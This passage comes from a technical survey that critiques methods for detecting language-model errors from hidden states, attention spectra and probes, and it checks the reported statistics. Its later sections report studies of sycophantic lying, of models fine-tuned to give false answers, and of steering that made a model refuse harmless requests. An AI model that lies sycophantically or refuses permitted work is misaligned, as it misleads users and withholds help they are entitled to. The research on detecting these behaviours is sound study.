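Local dimension differs from effective rank, which fits straight directions to a whole set of states. States along a tightly coiled wire have a local dimension of 1, because the wire is nearly straight at close range, but their effective rank can approach 3. Estimating a state's local dimension requires neighbouring states, so the method needs a reference collection of states from other texts.

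Yin and colleagues argue that methods based on entropy or on a model's stated confidence are often impractical, sensitive to their settings and unreliable for generated text. They report that local intrinsic dimension was effective on four question-answering datasets. The measure may detect an error that the model repeats, because it doesn't depend on agreement between samples. But it could still miss a false answer whose neighbourhood closely resembles that of a true one.

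### In-context sharpness

An early single-answer method compares an answer with the hidden states of the prompt. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, studied LLaMA-2-7B-chat on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Fabrizio Spada passed away in". They took the hidden state of each prompt token at layer 26 of 32 and applied the unembedding matrix to it. This gives a probability $s_i$ for the candidate answer, such as "Rome", at each position $i$. They then turned these values into weights over the $t$ prompt tokens and computed the entropy of the weights:

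$$\tilde P_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{t}e^{s_m}},\qquad E=-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\tilde P_i\ln\tilde P_i.$$

Correct answers tended to have lower entropy, meaning that a few prompt tokens pointed to them much more strongly than the rest. Entropy separated true answers from false ones supplied by the dataset with an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 26 and 0.76 at layer 28, but a model's own mistakes may be more plausible than the supplied ones. When Chen and colleagues added entropy to the model's ordinary probabilities, the AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.727 on the supplied answers, and from 0.721 to 0.742 on a set that included the model's own errors.

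The formula works better for comparing candidate answers to one prompt than for comparing different prompts. Each $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so the weights can't become very uneven. For a prompt of ten tokens, the entropy is 2.30 if every $s_i$ is the same, and 2.23 if one $s_i$ is 1 and the rest are 0. Adding one more token to the prompt raises the entropy by about 0.1, which is more than the 0.07 difference between those two cases.

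### Dispersion within one answer

Another way to avoid sampling is to measure how much the hidden states change from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-chat by computing the effective rank of every three consecutive layers in a single answer and averaging the results. The average was around 1.9 for nearly all answers, right or wrong, and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was only about 0.57. They argue that randomness in generation hides the model's lack of knowledge within any single answer, but they call their theoretical argument heuristic.

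Srey and colleagues got much better results by training a classifier on such measurements. For every token of an answer, they compute three numbers. One is the log-determinant of the covariance of the token's states across layers, with a small constant added as in EigenScore. Another is the circular variance,

$$c_t=1-\left\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^\ell}{\|h_t^\ell\|}\right\|,$$

which is 0 if the states at all layers point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The last is the prediction entropy at that token. A small transformer reads these numbers in order, together with a compressed version of the hidden states, and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

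The order matters because an error may affect only one token. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the log-determinant spikes at the error, "Portugal" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). An average over the whole sentence could hide that spike.

Across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the new method had an average AUROC of 0.795. TAD, a classifier trained mainly on attention weights and token probabilities, reached 0.764, and semantic entropy about 0.69. Scores varied widely between tasks. With Llama-3.2-3B, the new method scored 0.893 on TriviaQA but 0.509 on MMLU, barely better than guessing.

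Dispersion accounts for only part of this performance. With Ministral-8B, the two dispersion measures alone reached an AUROC of 0.713. Adding prediction entropy raised this to 0.763, and the full method reached 0.781. Hidden states without any of the three measures scored 0.755.

Transfer to other datasets was poor. When Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC was 0.494 for the hidden-state classifier, 0.606 for the three measures and 0.587 for the full method. The measures generalised better than the hidden states, as the researchers claim, but an AUROC of 0.6 is too low for most uses.

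Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, found a similar trade-off. They turned each layer's state into a probability distribution by applying a softmax over its coordinates, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how different two distributions are) between every pair of layers. They trained a classifier to predict from these divergences whether an answer is correct. Compared with a linear probe on the hidden states, the classifier scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower in area under the precision-recall curve on the dataset it was trained on, and 1.0 to 2.9 points higher on other datasets.

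Badash and colleagues also tested the classifiers' probabilities with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The score improved by 1.5 to 4.9 points within datasets and by 4.3 to 21.0 points across datasets. Some of that gain might disappear if both classifiers' probabilities were adjusted on held-out data, a standard step that they left for later work. The softmax is also sensitive to massive activations, because one very large coordinate can take nearly all the probability.

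### The spectral form factor of attention maps

In *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, Khazem (2026) uses attention weights to look for wrong answers. For each layer, he averages the weights over heads and treats the result as a network, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. The network's Laplacian is $D-\tilde A$, where $\tilde A$ is the symmetrized matrix of links and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde A$. The Laplacian's eigenvalues describe how well connected the network is.

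The spectral form factor comes from random matrix theory and is sensitive to the gaps between eigenvalues. After rescaling the $n$ eigenvalues to $\hat\lambda_k$ so that the average gap is about 1, Khazem computes

$$g(t)=\frac{\big(\sum_k\cos(t\hat\lambda_k)\big)^2+\big(\sum_k\sin(t\hat\lambda_k)\big)^2}{n^2}$$

at 30 values of $t$. He combines these with quantities borrowed from thermodynamics, such as free energy and heat capacity, and trains a logistic regression on them.

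A simpler statistic is the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps between eigenvalues, averaged over the spectrum. In large random symmetric matrices, eigenvalues tend not to lie close together, and the average is about 0.536. For eigenvalues placed independently at random, it is 0.386. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, Khazem reports averages of 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones.

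He tested six models on six datasets and reports a mean AUROC of 0.763. Several of the paper's claims don't hold up or don't agree with each other:

- The introduction claims a gain of 6.5 points over the strongest spectral baseline. The tables show a gain of 2.4 points over the strongest, GoR-4 (0.739), and 6.5 points over a weaker one.
- The main results give a mean AUROC of 0.763, but the tests of individual components give 0.798 for what should be the same method on the same 36 combinations of model and dataset.
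- A theorem guarantees a minimum AUROC for a version that needs no training. With the values Khazem measured, the guarantee is at most 0.31, which is below chance and so of no practical use.
- A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B did better on five other models than the main results for the same dataset in five of six cases. On competition mathematics, it averaged 0.840, compared with 0.683 in the main results. Classifiers usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar models, so a gain this large needs an explanation.

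The untrained version averaged 0.71, but correct answers had more random-matrix-like spectra than wrong ones on the four question-answering datasets and less random-matrix-like spectra on the two mathematics datasets. A user would need labelled answers from each kind of task to know which direction signals an error. The reported advantage over EigenScore (0.680) and semantic entropy (0.650) isn't a fair comparison, because Khazem notes that those figures come from earlier papers with different set-ups. The attention spectrum may well contain useful information, but these results need independent replication.

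### Probes, sampling and attention on the same models

Aiersilan ran four kinds of detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned and quantised to 4 bits (stored with about 4 bits per weight so that they fit on a small graphics card). The detectors were probes on each layer's hidden states, EigenScore, agreement between five sampled answers, and the entropy of attention from the answer's last token. Each dataset had up to 400 items. FEVER consists of claims to check against Wikipedia, and the synthetic set covers simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models:

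| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Answer agreement | Attention entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.478–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.465–0.522 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.425–0.502 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.639–0.774 |

The design of the test made it almost inevitable that the probes would win easily and EigenScore would look useless. The true and false answers to each prompt came from the datasets, not from the models. The probe used the hidden states for the supplied answer, while EigenScore and answer agreement used new samples from the prompt alone. Since a true answer and its false partner share a prompt, these two methods give both the same score apart from sampling noise, and their expected AUROC is exactly 0.5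 regardless of how good they are. Aiersilan recognises this mismatch and doesn't treat it as a flaw in the sampling methods. EigenScore averaged 0.76 when Wang and colleagues tested it on answers that the models themselves had produced.

The probe results are probably too high as well. The synthetic set has 400 items but draws on only 78 countries, elements, books and planets, so most facts in the test split must also appear in training. A language model wrote HaluEval's false answers, and a probe may recognise their style. Aiersilan also reports the best layer for each dataset, apparently chosen using the same test scores, which come from only about 80 items. The AUROC was still above 0.9 on TruthfulQA, a harder test, so the models' states clearly distinguish many supplied true answers from supplied false ones. Aiersilan didn't test whether such a probe also works on unfamiliar data.

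Attention entropy worked well only on HaluEval, where the prompt includes a passage containing the relevant facts. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the supporting words when the passage backs the answer. But the best results came from the first block, which has done very little processing of the text. Answer length may also explain part of the effect, because longer answers give attention more positions to spread over. Scoring the same items by answer length alone would show how much it explains.

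### Thresholds after fine-tuning

A developer has to choose a threshold to use any of these detectors, and fine-tuning can make that threshold wrong even if the AUROC doesn't change. EigenScore is especially vulnerable because it depends on the length of the hidden states. In the made-up example above, a threshold of −64 flags an even split between two answers (−63.6) but not a single odd answer out of ten (−64.6). If fine-tuning doubled the length of every state but left the model's answers unchanged, the single odd answer would score −63.2 and the same threshold would flag it.

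Real scores also vary between models. In the examples from Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the same answer about Gagarin every time and had an EigenScore of −61.7, while Mistral-7B gave two wordings for Vesta and had a lower score, −62.1. (Their implementation must differ somewhat from Aiersilan's formula, which gives −69.1 for identical answers.) These are different models, not two versions of one, but they show that a given EigenScore has no fixed meaning.

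Effective rank depends on how the model writes, though not on the length of the states. If SFT teaches a model to reply in full sentences, correct answers will vary more in wording and their effective rank will rise, so a threshold from the base model will produce more false alarms. Training that makes answers less varied would lower effective rank. Li and colleagues interpreted their RLVR results as a loss of exploration, and a model that explores less may repeat its errors more consistently. The base model's threshold would then miss more of them. Local intrinsic dimension has a similar problem, because fine-tuning can move the states away from the reference collection.

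The experiments above don't test any of this directly. Srey and colleagues changed the dataset but not the model, and Aiersilan left the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models for future work. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained neuron classifiers on instruction-tuned models and found that they still separated right from wrong answers better than chance in the base models. This suggests that some of the ranking carries over, though in the reverse direction, from tuned model to base. A classifier that ranks answers well may still need a new threshold.

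The safe course is to set the threshold again using labelled answers from the fine-tuned model. If the detector flags 20% of 200 correct answers, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a large shift. The same labelled answers can also show whether the AUROC has changed, if they include enough wrong ones.

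## Ranking models by their internal measures

To choose between models, developers need one score for each model rather than one for each answer. If internal measures computed on ordinary text could provide that score, developers could compare models without labelled questions. The most direct test so far covers only eight models, and differences in their size may explain its main result. In this section, reliability mostly means accuracy, usually on multiple-choice questions.

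### A profile from unlabelled text

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* profiles eight models on 100 unlabelled prompts, each cut to lengths from 20 to 150 tokens in steps of 10. A model's profile consists of its lowest prediction entropy at any of these lengths, averaged over the prompts, and its highest effective rank and participation ratio in the last layer.

They compared these profiles with published benchmark scores on MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions). All nine correlations were negative, between about −0.75 and −0.32, so models with lower entropy and more compact hidden states tended to score higher. Only the correlation between entropy and BIG-Bench Hard was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

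Eight models are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that benchmarks and profiles carry related but distinct information. With a sample that small, a correlation of −0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.94 to 0.01, so the two could carry almost the same information or be unrelated.

### Two purpose-built tasks

The researchers also designed two tasks to match their measures. One, Ambiguous Reasoning, gives the model the start of a sentence, two possible continuations and a hint. For example, the sentence begins "She deposited money at the", the options are a bank branch and a river bank, and the hint mentions a muddy shore. The correct answer is the river bank, although the opening clearly suggests the branch.

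The prompt also includes a question about whether the opening is ambiguous, but only the final choice is scored, so the task measures whether a model follows the hint, not whether it recognises uncertainty. The 100 prompts consist of 20 items repeated five times each. Two of the eight models scored 0.48, the same score a model would get by always choosing the first option.

Models with lower entropy did better on this task, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the prefix schedule, the set of lengths at which the researchers measured entropy. The p-values for the last three rows follow from the reported correlations:

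| Prefix lengths | Correlation between entropy and accuracy | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 150 tokens (main profile) | −0.79 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 100 tokens | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| 20 to 200 tokens | −0.60 | 0.12 |
| 50 to 500 tokens | −0.87 | 0.005 |

Part of the explanation may be that several Qwen models have almost no entropy after 10 tokens, which is why the main profile omits that length. But the schedule from 20 to 200 tokens also omits it and covers nearly the same range as the main profile. A modest change in the schedule can therefore determine whether the result is significant.

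In Symbolic Pattern Completion, a model is given a sequence such as DYDYDY and has to produce the next two to four symbols. Models with a lower participation ratio scored higher (r = −0.79, p = 0.02), as did models with a lower effective rank (r = −0.71, p = 0.047). But the score counts matching symbols regardless of their order. If the right continuation is DYDY, a model that writes YDYD gets full marks even though it has broken the pattern.

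The researchers acknowledge that results on tasks built around the measures might correlate with them only because of how the tasks were built, so they also tested effective rank on an existing task, Dyck-languages, in which a model must close a series of brackets correctly. The rank correlation was similar, at −0.69, but not quite significant (p = 0.058).

### TruthfulQA and model size

As an outside test of truthfulness, the researchers used the first 200 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form. They scored each option by its average log-probability per token and counted a question as correct if the reference answer scored highest. Entropy, measured on the general prompts rather than the TruthfulQA questions, had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy (p = 0.017), which weakened to −0.29 (p = 0.48) after adjusting for model size.

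The adjusted figure is a partial correlation. It asks whether models with lower entropy than their size predicts also have higher accuracy than their size predicts. For entropy $x$, accuracy $y$ and size $z$, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}},$$

and applying the formula to rank correlations gives a partial rank correlation. Entropy had an ordinary correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Suppose size also has a rank correlation of −0.85 with entropy, and one of 0.85 with accuracy. The numerator is then −0.80 + 0.72, or about −0.08, and the denominator is 0.28. The result is −0.28, close to the reported value.

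The 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.86 to 0.59, which is too wide to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. If larger models were more accurate because they had lower entropy, adjusting for size would also remove a real effect. But a user normally knows a model's size already, and these data don't show that entropy helps predict accuracy once size is known.

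The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, to rate the eight models' answers to 40 TruthfulQA questions. Models with lower entropy got higher reliability ratings (rank correlation −0.73, p = 0.04) and made fewer false claims. These figures are also not adjusted for model size, so differences in size may partly explain them.

The TruthfulQA results all concern prediction entropy. The researchers do not report how TruthfulQA scores correlate with effective rank or participation ratio, the two measures of hidden-state geometry. Adjusting for model size weakened the correlation between Dyck-languages and effective rank to −0.55 (p = 0.16), but the correlations with Symbolic Pattern Completion remained strong, at −0.82 for effective rank and −0.90 for participation ratio. The best evidence for the two geometric measures therefore comes from a task that the researchers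 designed to match them and that has little to do with truthfulness.

### Eight models and at least 16 correlations

With eight models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to reach p < 0.05. Any significant result will therefore look strong, even if the true relationship is weak. The models aren't fully independent either, because five come from the same family and probably share much of their training data and design.

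The researchers tested at least 16 correlations: nine with benchmarks, three with their own tasks, one each with TruthfulQA and Dyck-languages, and two with the judge's ratings. They did not correct for multiple tests. If none of these relationships were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 56%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. The TruthfulQA result, with a p-value of 0.017, would then not be significant.

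Seven of the 16 p-values are below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about one on average. But the tests all use the same eight models, so a single common cause, such as model size, could produce several of these low values.

The p-values for the partial correlations also seem too small. They match a calculation with six degrees of freedom, which is right for an ordinary correlation among eight models, but adjusting for size leaves only five. Using five would not change the main conclusions, but it would raise the p-value for entropy and TruthfulQA from 0.48 to 0.53 and roughly double those for Symbolic Pattern Completion, to 0.024 for effective rank and 0.006 for participation ratio.

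### Confidence and calibration

The researchers present their profiles as a complement to benchmarks. Benchmark scores can be too high if test questions appeared in the training data, and models with similar scores can differ internally. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B, for instance, do about equally well on BIG-Bench Hard, but Qwen-3B has much more compact hidden states. A profile needs no labelled data and takes two to four minutes on one graphics card. The researchers suggest using profiles to choose models for particular tasks and to detect unusual input to a deployed model.

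Profiles have the advantage of taking little compute, but an internal difference matters to a user only if it predicts a difference in behaviour. The researchers didn't test whether profiles help people choose better models or detect unusual input in deployment.

They also warn that "confidence is not calibration", because a model can be confidently wrong, and they recommend reading entropy alongside calibration measures. For example, doubling all of a model's output scores before the softmax would lower its entropy without changing its most likely next token at any step. A model that always picks that token would make the same mistakes with more confidence. The warning fits poorly with a figure caption in the same paper, which suggests that the model with the lowest entropy may suit tasks where hallucination is a concern.

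### Adding geometry to model size

Testing whether an internal measure improves on a prediction from model size alone is more useful than testing whether it correlates with accuracy. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, ran this test on 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. He predicted each model's average accuracy from the other 13 models, first using only size and then adding measures of how token states vary together within a prompt. Adding these measures raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.811 to 0.938, and the resulting predictions correctly ranked Qwen2.5-7B first.

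However, size alone predicted the accuracy values themselves more closely. One or two models could also account for most of the improvement in ranking, because placing just one of 14 models seven places too high, with the rest in the right relative order, lowers the rank correlation to 0.88. Eliasof measured the geometry on the benchmark prompts, so his result doesn't show that general text would be enough. The geometry also predicted which individual answers were correct in some cases, but not consistently in the larger models.

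Other comparisons of models have had mixed results on whether compact representations are better. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate Llama models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer, but calls the measure only a "weak proxy" for how well a model generalises. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that better models generally had a higher effective rank, but measured it mainly in the unembedding matrix rather than in hidden states.

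### Four small models on TruthfulQA

Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, studied written answers to TruthfulQA instead of multiple-choice scores. They gave 790 questions to four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and always chose the most likely next token. Two researchers judged the answers, agreeing on 88% before they settled their differences. The table gives the average prediction entropy over the generated tokens, and the change from the first fifth of an answer to the last:

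| Model | Generated tokens | Prediction entropy | Change in entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 26 | 0.124 | −0.526 |
| Qwen-1.7B | 431 | 0.374 | +0.255 |
| Llama-1B | 360 | 0.570 | −0.388 |
| Gemma-1B | 133 | 0.678 | +0.489 |

Adeseye and colleagues describe DeepSeek as deterministic and Gemma as exploratory. They report that DeepSeek gave the largest share of "best" answers (21%) and that Gemma hallucinated most in the incorrect categories. They conclude from this that truthfulness emerges from structured patterns of entropy and attention.

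Their results can't support that conclusion, because they don't compare the entropy of right and wrong answers within any model or report an AUROC. They say low entropy is usual for accurate outputs but may also cause confident errors. With four models, even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so no rank correlation across these models could be significant at the 0.05 level.

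The table probably describes one answer from each model, rather than averages over the 790 questions. As a model generates text, it stores a fixed amount of data in memory for each token, which is 65,536 bytes for Llama-1B at 32-bit precision. The paper lists a prompt of 46 tokens and an answer of 360, which would need 25.375 MB, exactly the maximum memory use it reports. The figures for the other three models also match. If the token counts were averages, the longest answers would have needed more than the reported maximum.

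The paper also links higher entropy to larger movements of the hidden states, and says that DeepSeek's move the least. But its figures give a smaller movement for Llama (9.7) than for DeepSeek (67.8), even though Llama's entropy is more than four times as high. Raw movement is also hard to compare between these models because the average length of a hidden state ranges from 13 in Llama to 6,420 in Gemma.

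### Many fine-tuned versions of one model

A better test would be to fine-tune one base model many times, keeping the parameter count and architecture fixed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5 between a measure and accuracy, the test would need about 29 versions, and for a correlation of −0.29, about 90. LoRA makes it practical to train dozens of versions, as Paul's 38 adapters for a single 3B model show.

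Kulkarni and colleagues show that effective rank does not reliably rank models by loss, even when the models are the same size. They trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, and systematically varied the amount of data and the training settings. As batch size (the amount of text per training step) increased, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix rose, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Keeping the learning rate higher towards the end of training also raised effective rank, and made the loss worse. Among the 28-million-parameter models, some with nearly the same loss had effective ranks of 40% of the maximum and others 80%.

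Effective rank also didn't reliably predict how well the models learned from fine-tuning on Python code. The last-layer hidden states varied less between models and didn't reliably predict performance either. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings. They used tiny models and measured loss, not truthfulness, but their controlled design is a good template.

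Researchers could fine-tune models with every combination of several datasets, objectives, batch sizes, learning rates and random seeds. They could then check whether a measure still predicts reliability among versions with the same settings. Versions trained on the same data resemble each other, so the analysis should treat them as a group, not as independent cases.

The researchers should fix the measure, layer, prompts and prefix schedule in advance, or choose them using half of the datasets and test them on the rest. They should score accuracy, calibration and honesty separately. They should also require the internal measure to beat a simple alternative, such as accuracy on 100 labelled questions. If it doesn't, it would mainly be useful when labels are unavailable. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether the relationship holds beyond the first.

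## Why these measures cannot locate truth

Reliability here means whether a model's hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones. Even if effective rank correctly ordered fine-tuned models by accuracy, it couldn't show what any of them represents as true. Effective rank, matrix entropy and sparsity are calculated without regard to which statements are true, so they can't identify a truth direction. Researchers usually find one by training probes on labelled examples, and even these probes often fail on unfamiliar material.

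### The invariance argument

Let each row of a state matrix $Z$ be the state for one statement, and let $\delta$ be the average state of the true statements minus the average state of the false ones. This vector gives a truth direction. Rotating every state means multiplying $Z$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged:

$$(ZQ)(ZQ)^\top=ZQQ^\top Z^\top=ZZ^\top$$

The eigenvalues therefore stay the same, and so do entropy, effective rank and participation ratio. But the truth direction becomes $Q^\top\delta$, which could be any direction, depending on the rotation.

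The eigenvalues also don't show which end of the truth direction is true. If a share $\pi$ of the statements is true, the covariance matrix of all the states is

$$\Sigma=W+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

where $W$ is the average covariance within the two groups. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$ and $\pi$ into $1-\pi$, and neither change affects $\Sigma$. Sorting the statements by some other property, such as their length, would divide $\Sigma$ differently between the two terms but leave the total as it was. Even the full covariance matrix, which holds much more information than its eigenvalues, is the same whichever property a researcher has in mind.

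### An example with 100 directions

Suppose the states vary equally along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, so that their effective rank is 100. Now shift the true statements by +1 and the false ones by −1 along one direction, keeping the spread within each group the same. If the states are normally distributed, a classifier that splits them at zero gets 84% right. The variance along that direction rises from 1 to 2 and the total from 100 to 101, so the effective rank becomes

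$$101\times2^{-2/101}\approx99.6.$$

A useful truth direction changes the effective rank by 0.4, from 100 to 99.6. Sampling error is about as large, since 10,000 independent rows drawn from 100 equal directions give a measured value of about 99.5. More data would make the change detectable but wouldn't identify its cause. If half the statements were formal and half informal, and this difference shifted the states by the same amount, the effective rank would also be 99.6.

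Separating true from false can also raise the effective rank. Suppose one of the 100 directions has a variance of only 0.5, which gives an effective rank of 99.8. Shifting true and false examples one standard deviation in opposite directions along it doubles its variance to 1. The classifier again gets 84% right, but the effective rank rises to 100.

Truth can account for much of the variance in hidden states if a researcher collects statements that differ in little else, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A change in effective rank might then reflect truth, but only because the researcher used truth labels to build the dataset.

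### Sparsity and prediction entropy

Rotation does change sparsity, so the part of the argument about rotation doesn't apply to it. But the usual sparsity indices use absolute values, so a coordinate that is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones contributes the same amount in both cases. If the coordinate were 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones, the hidden states for true statements would be sparser by one coordinate in 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without labels, a researcher couldn't tell whether the sparser states belonged to the true or the false statements, or whether the difference had anything to do with truth.

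Prediction entropy has a similar limitation because it does not depend on which token has which probability. If a model judging a statement gives "True" a probability of 0.9 and "False" 0.1, its prediction entropy is 0.325. Swapping the two probabilities reverses the judgement but leaves the entropy unchanged.

### Large directions and useful directions

The directions that most affect effective rank may contribute little to a model's answers, as deletion tests by Li and colleagues showed for OLMo 2 7B. The same was true of Pythia-1B, which answered 83.8% of SciQ questions correctly. Removing the ten directions with the largest eigenvalues raised its score slightly, to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 22.5%, which is no better than guessing among SciQ's four options.

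In a made-up spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues that follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the top ten hold 39% of the variance. Removing them raises the effective rank from about 180 to 467, and keeping only them lowers it to about 7. Such a deletion could more than double effective rank while barely changing accuracy.

The removal result is more informative here than the collapse, because keeping only ten directions probably destroys information about the wording of the question and the options. The model would then fail no matter where it represented the correct answer. Li and colleagues chose the directions by variance rather than by how well they separate true from false, so neither result locates a truth direction.

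### A correctness signal in two to eight dimensions

Given labelled answers, a few dimensions are enough to separate right from wrong fairly well. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers. It used partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels. Performance peaked with two to eight dimensions in every model, and even one dimension gave an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.93.

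The range of two to eight is how many dimensions work best for a particular classifier trained on limited data, not how many carry information about correctness. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, which Cho and colleagues attribute to uninformative variation in the extra dimensions. But an ordinary linear probe on all of GPT-2's coordinates reached 0.80, so some useful information lay outside the best three.

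Within these small subspaces, a simple rule that compares a state's distances from the average correct answer and the average incorrect one worked about as well as a trained probe. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ mainly in their averages, not in their spread, as in the 100-direction example. The classifier in that example has an AUROC of 0.92, the same as their linear probes on Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The strength of the example's signal is therefore realistic, although real states don't vary equally in every direction.

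General features of the states, computed without labels, did much worse than the labelled probe, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62. Correlations with sparsity, vector length and average activation stayed below 0.15. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, can find a truth direction without labels by using the logical consistency between contrasting answers to a question. It reached AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.85 on four models, below the labelled probe in each case. Effective rank, entropy and sparsity use neither labels nor this kind of logical relationship. Cho and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of all the states together. A lower dimension tended to go with better detection (r = −0.43), but it accounted for only 18% of the variation. They conclude that the orientation of the subspace matters more than its dimension.

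A geometric measure can track truth when its definition includes labels. Aiersilan divided the distance between the average true and false states by the spread within each group. In the example layer profile for Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio levelled off at about the depth where probes worked best. Reassigning the labels at random would change this ratio but not the effective rank.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. In Qwen2-7B, adding the probe's direction to the hidden states during generation lowered the error rate to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. This is evidence that the direction influences answers, though the correctness of most answers did not change.

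### The truth direction after post-training

Du and colleagues computed truth directions for the base, SFT and fully post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. They trained probes on five of six sets of simple statements and tested them on the remaining set, rotating which set was left out. A probe from the base model classified 81% to 99% of statements correctly on the fully post-trained model's states. It was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse than that model's own probe, and sometimes it was better. The base model's direction also changed the later models' true-or-false judgements about as effectively as their own directions did.

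The direction associated with refusal did change. Adding the fully post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless test requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Post-training can therefore preserve one direction and replace another in the same network, and a single effective rank for each layer can't show whether a given direction was preserved or replaced.

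Li and colleagues' SFT stage started from the same base model and followed nearly the same Tülu recipe as the SFT model that Du and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues found that last-layer effective rank rose during this stage, while Du and colleagues found that the truth direction for simple statements changed little after SFT. The two groups used different layers and texts, so measuring both quantities on the same hidden states would be a stronger test of whether effective rank can change without the truth direction changing much.

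Later work qualifies the finding that post-training preserves truth directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer because a user who claims expertise prefers another. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The two findings are compatible, because post-training could preserve the direction for simple facts while moving the representation of sycophantic answers further from it.

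### Predicting errors without locating truth

A measure can predict errors without representing truth. Difficult questions may produce both scattered hidden states and more wrong answers, in which case scatter will predict errors even though neither high nor low scatter corresponds to truth. Sampling-based detectors such as EigenScore show that predicting errors this way can work.

Predicting errors from scattered hidden states depends on a connection between scatter and error, which researchers need labelled answers to establish. That connection can reverse between kinds of task, as it did for Khazem's attention spectra, and it can disappear when an error has a different cause. For example, a model that confidently repeats a misconception or deliberately gives a false answer may not have unusually scattered states.

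Cho and colleagues tested the Hidden Score, a spectral score that needs neither labels nor repeated sampling. It comes from LLM-Check, a 2024 detector, and averages the logarithms of the singular values of one text's centred token states. On GPT-2-Large and TruthfulQA, its best AUROC over eight layers was 0.53, even after they reversed its sign. Distance to the two labelled averages reached 0.79 on the same data. GPT-2-Large is a weak, old model and did not write the answers, so the test doesn't show that spectral scores always fail. Cho and colleagues also point out that the two methods have different purposes, since labelled pairs of answers aren't available when a deployed model writes freely.

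### Models fine-tuned on falsehoods

Training models to give wrong answers offers another way to test whether effective rank reflects truthfulness. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two LoRA versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes separated the "honest" and "dishonest" states almost perfectly, with a best AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model.

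Effective rank ranged from 60 to 260 across the layers of two Gemma 2 models but collapsed towards 1 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A probe could separate the two conditions almost perfectly whether effective rank was high or low. The low values may be unrelated to honesty, because Zolfaghari averaged the token states of each text, and massive activations can dominate such averages when texts differ in length.

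The experiment doesn't show whether training on falsehoods raises or lowers effective rank, because Zolfaghari computed it from the honest and dishonest states together. Measuring each version separately on identical text would answer that question.

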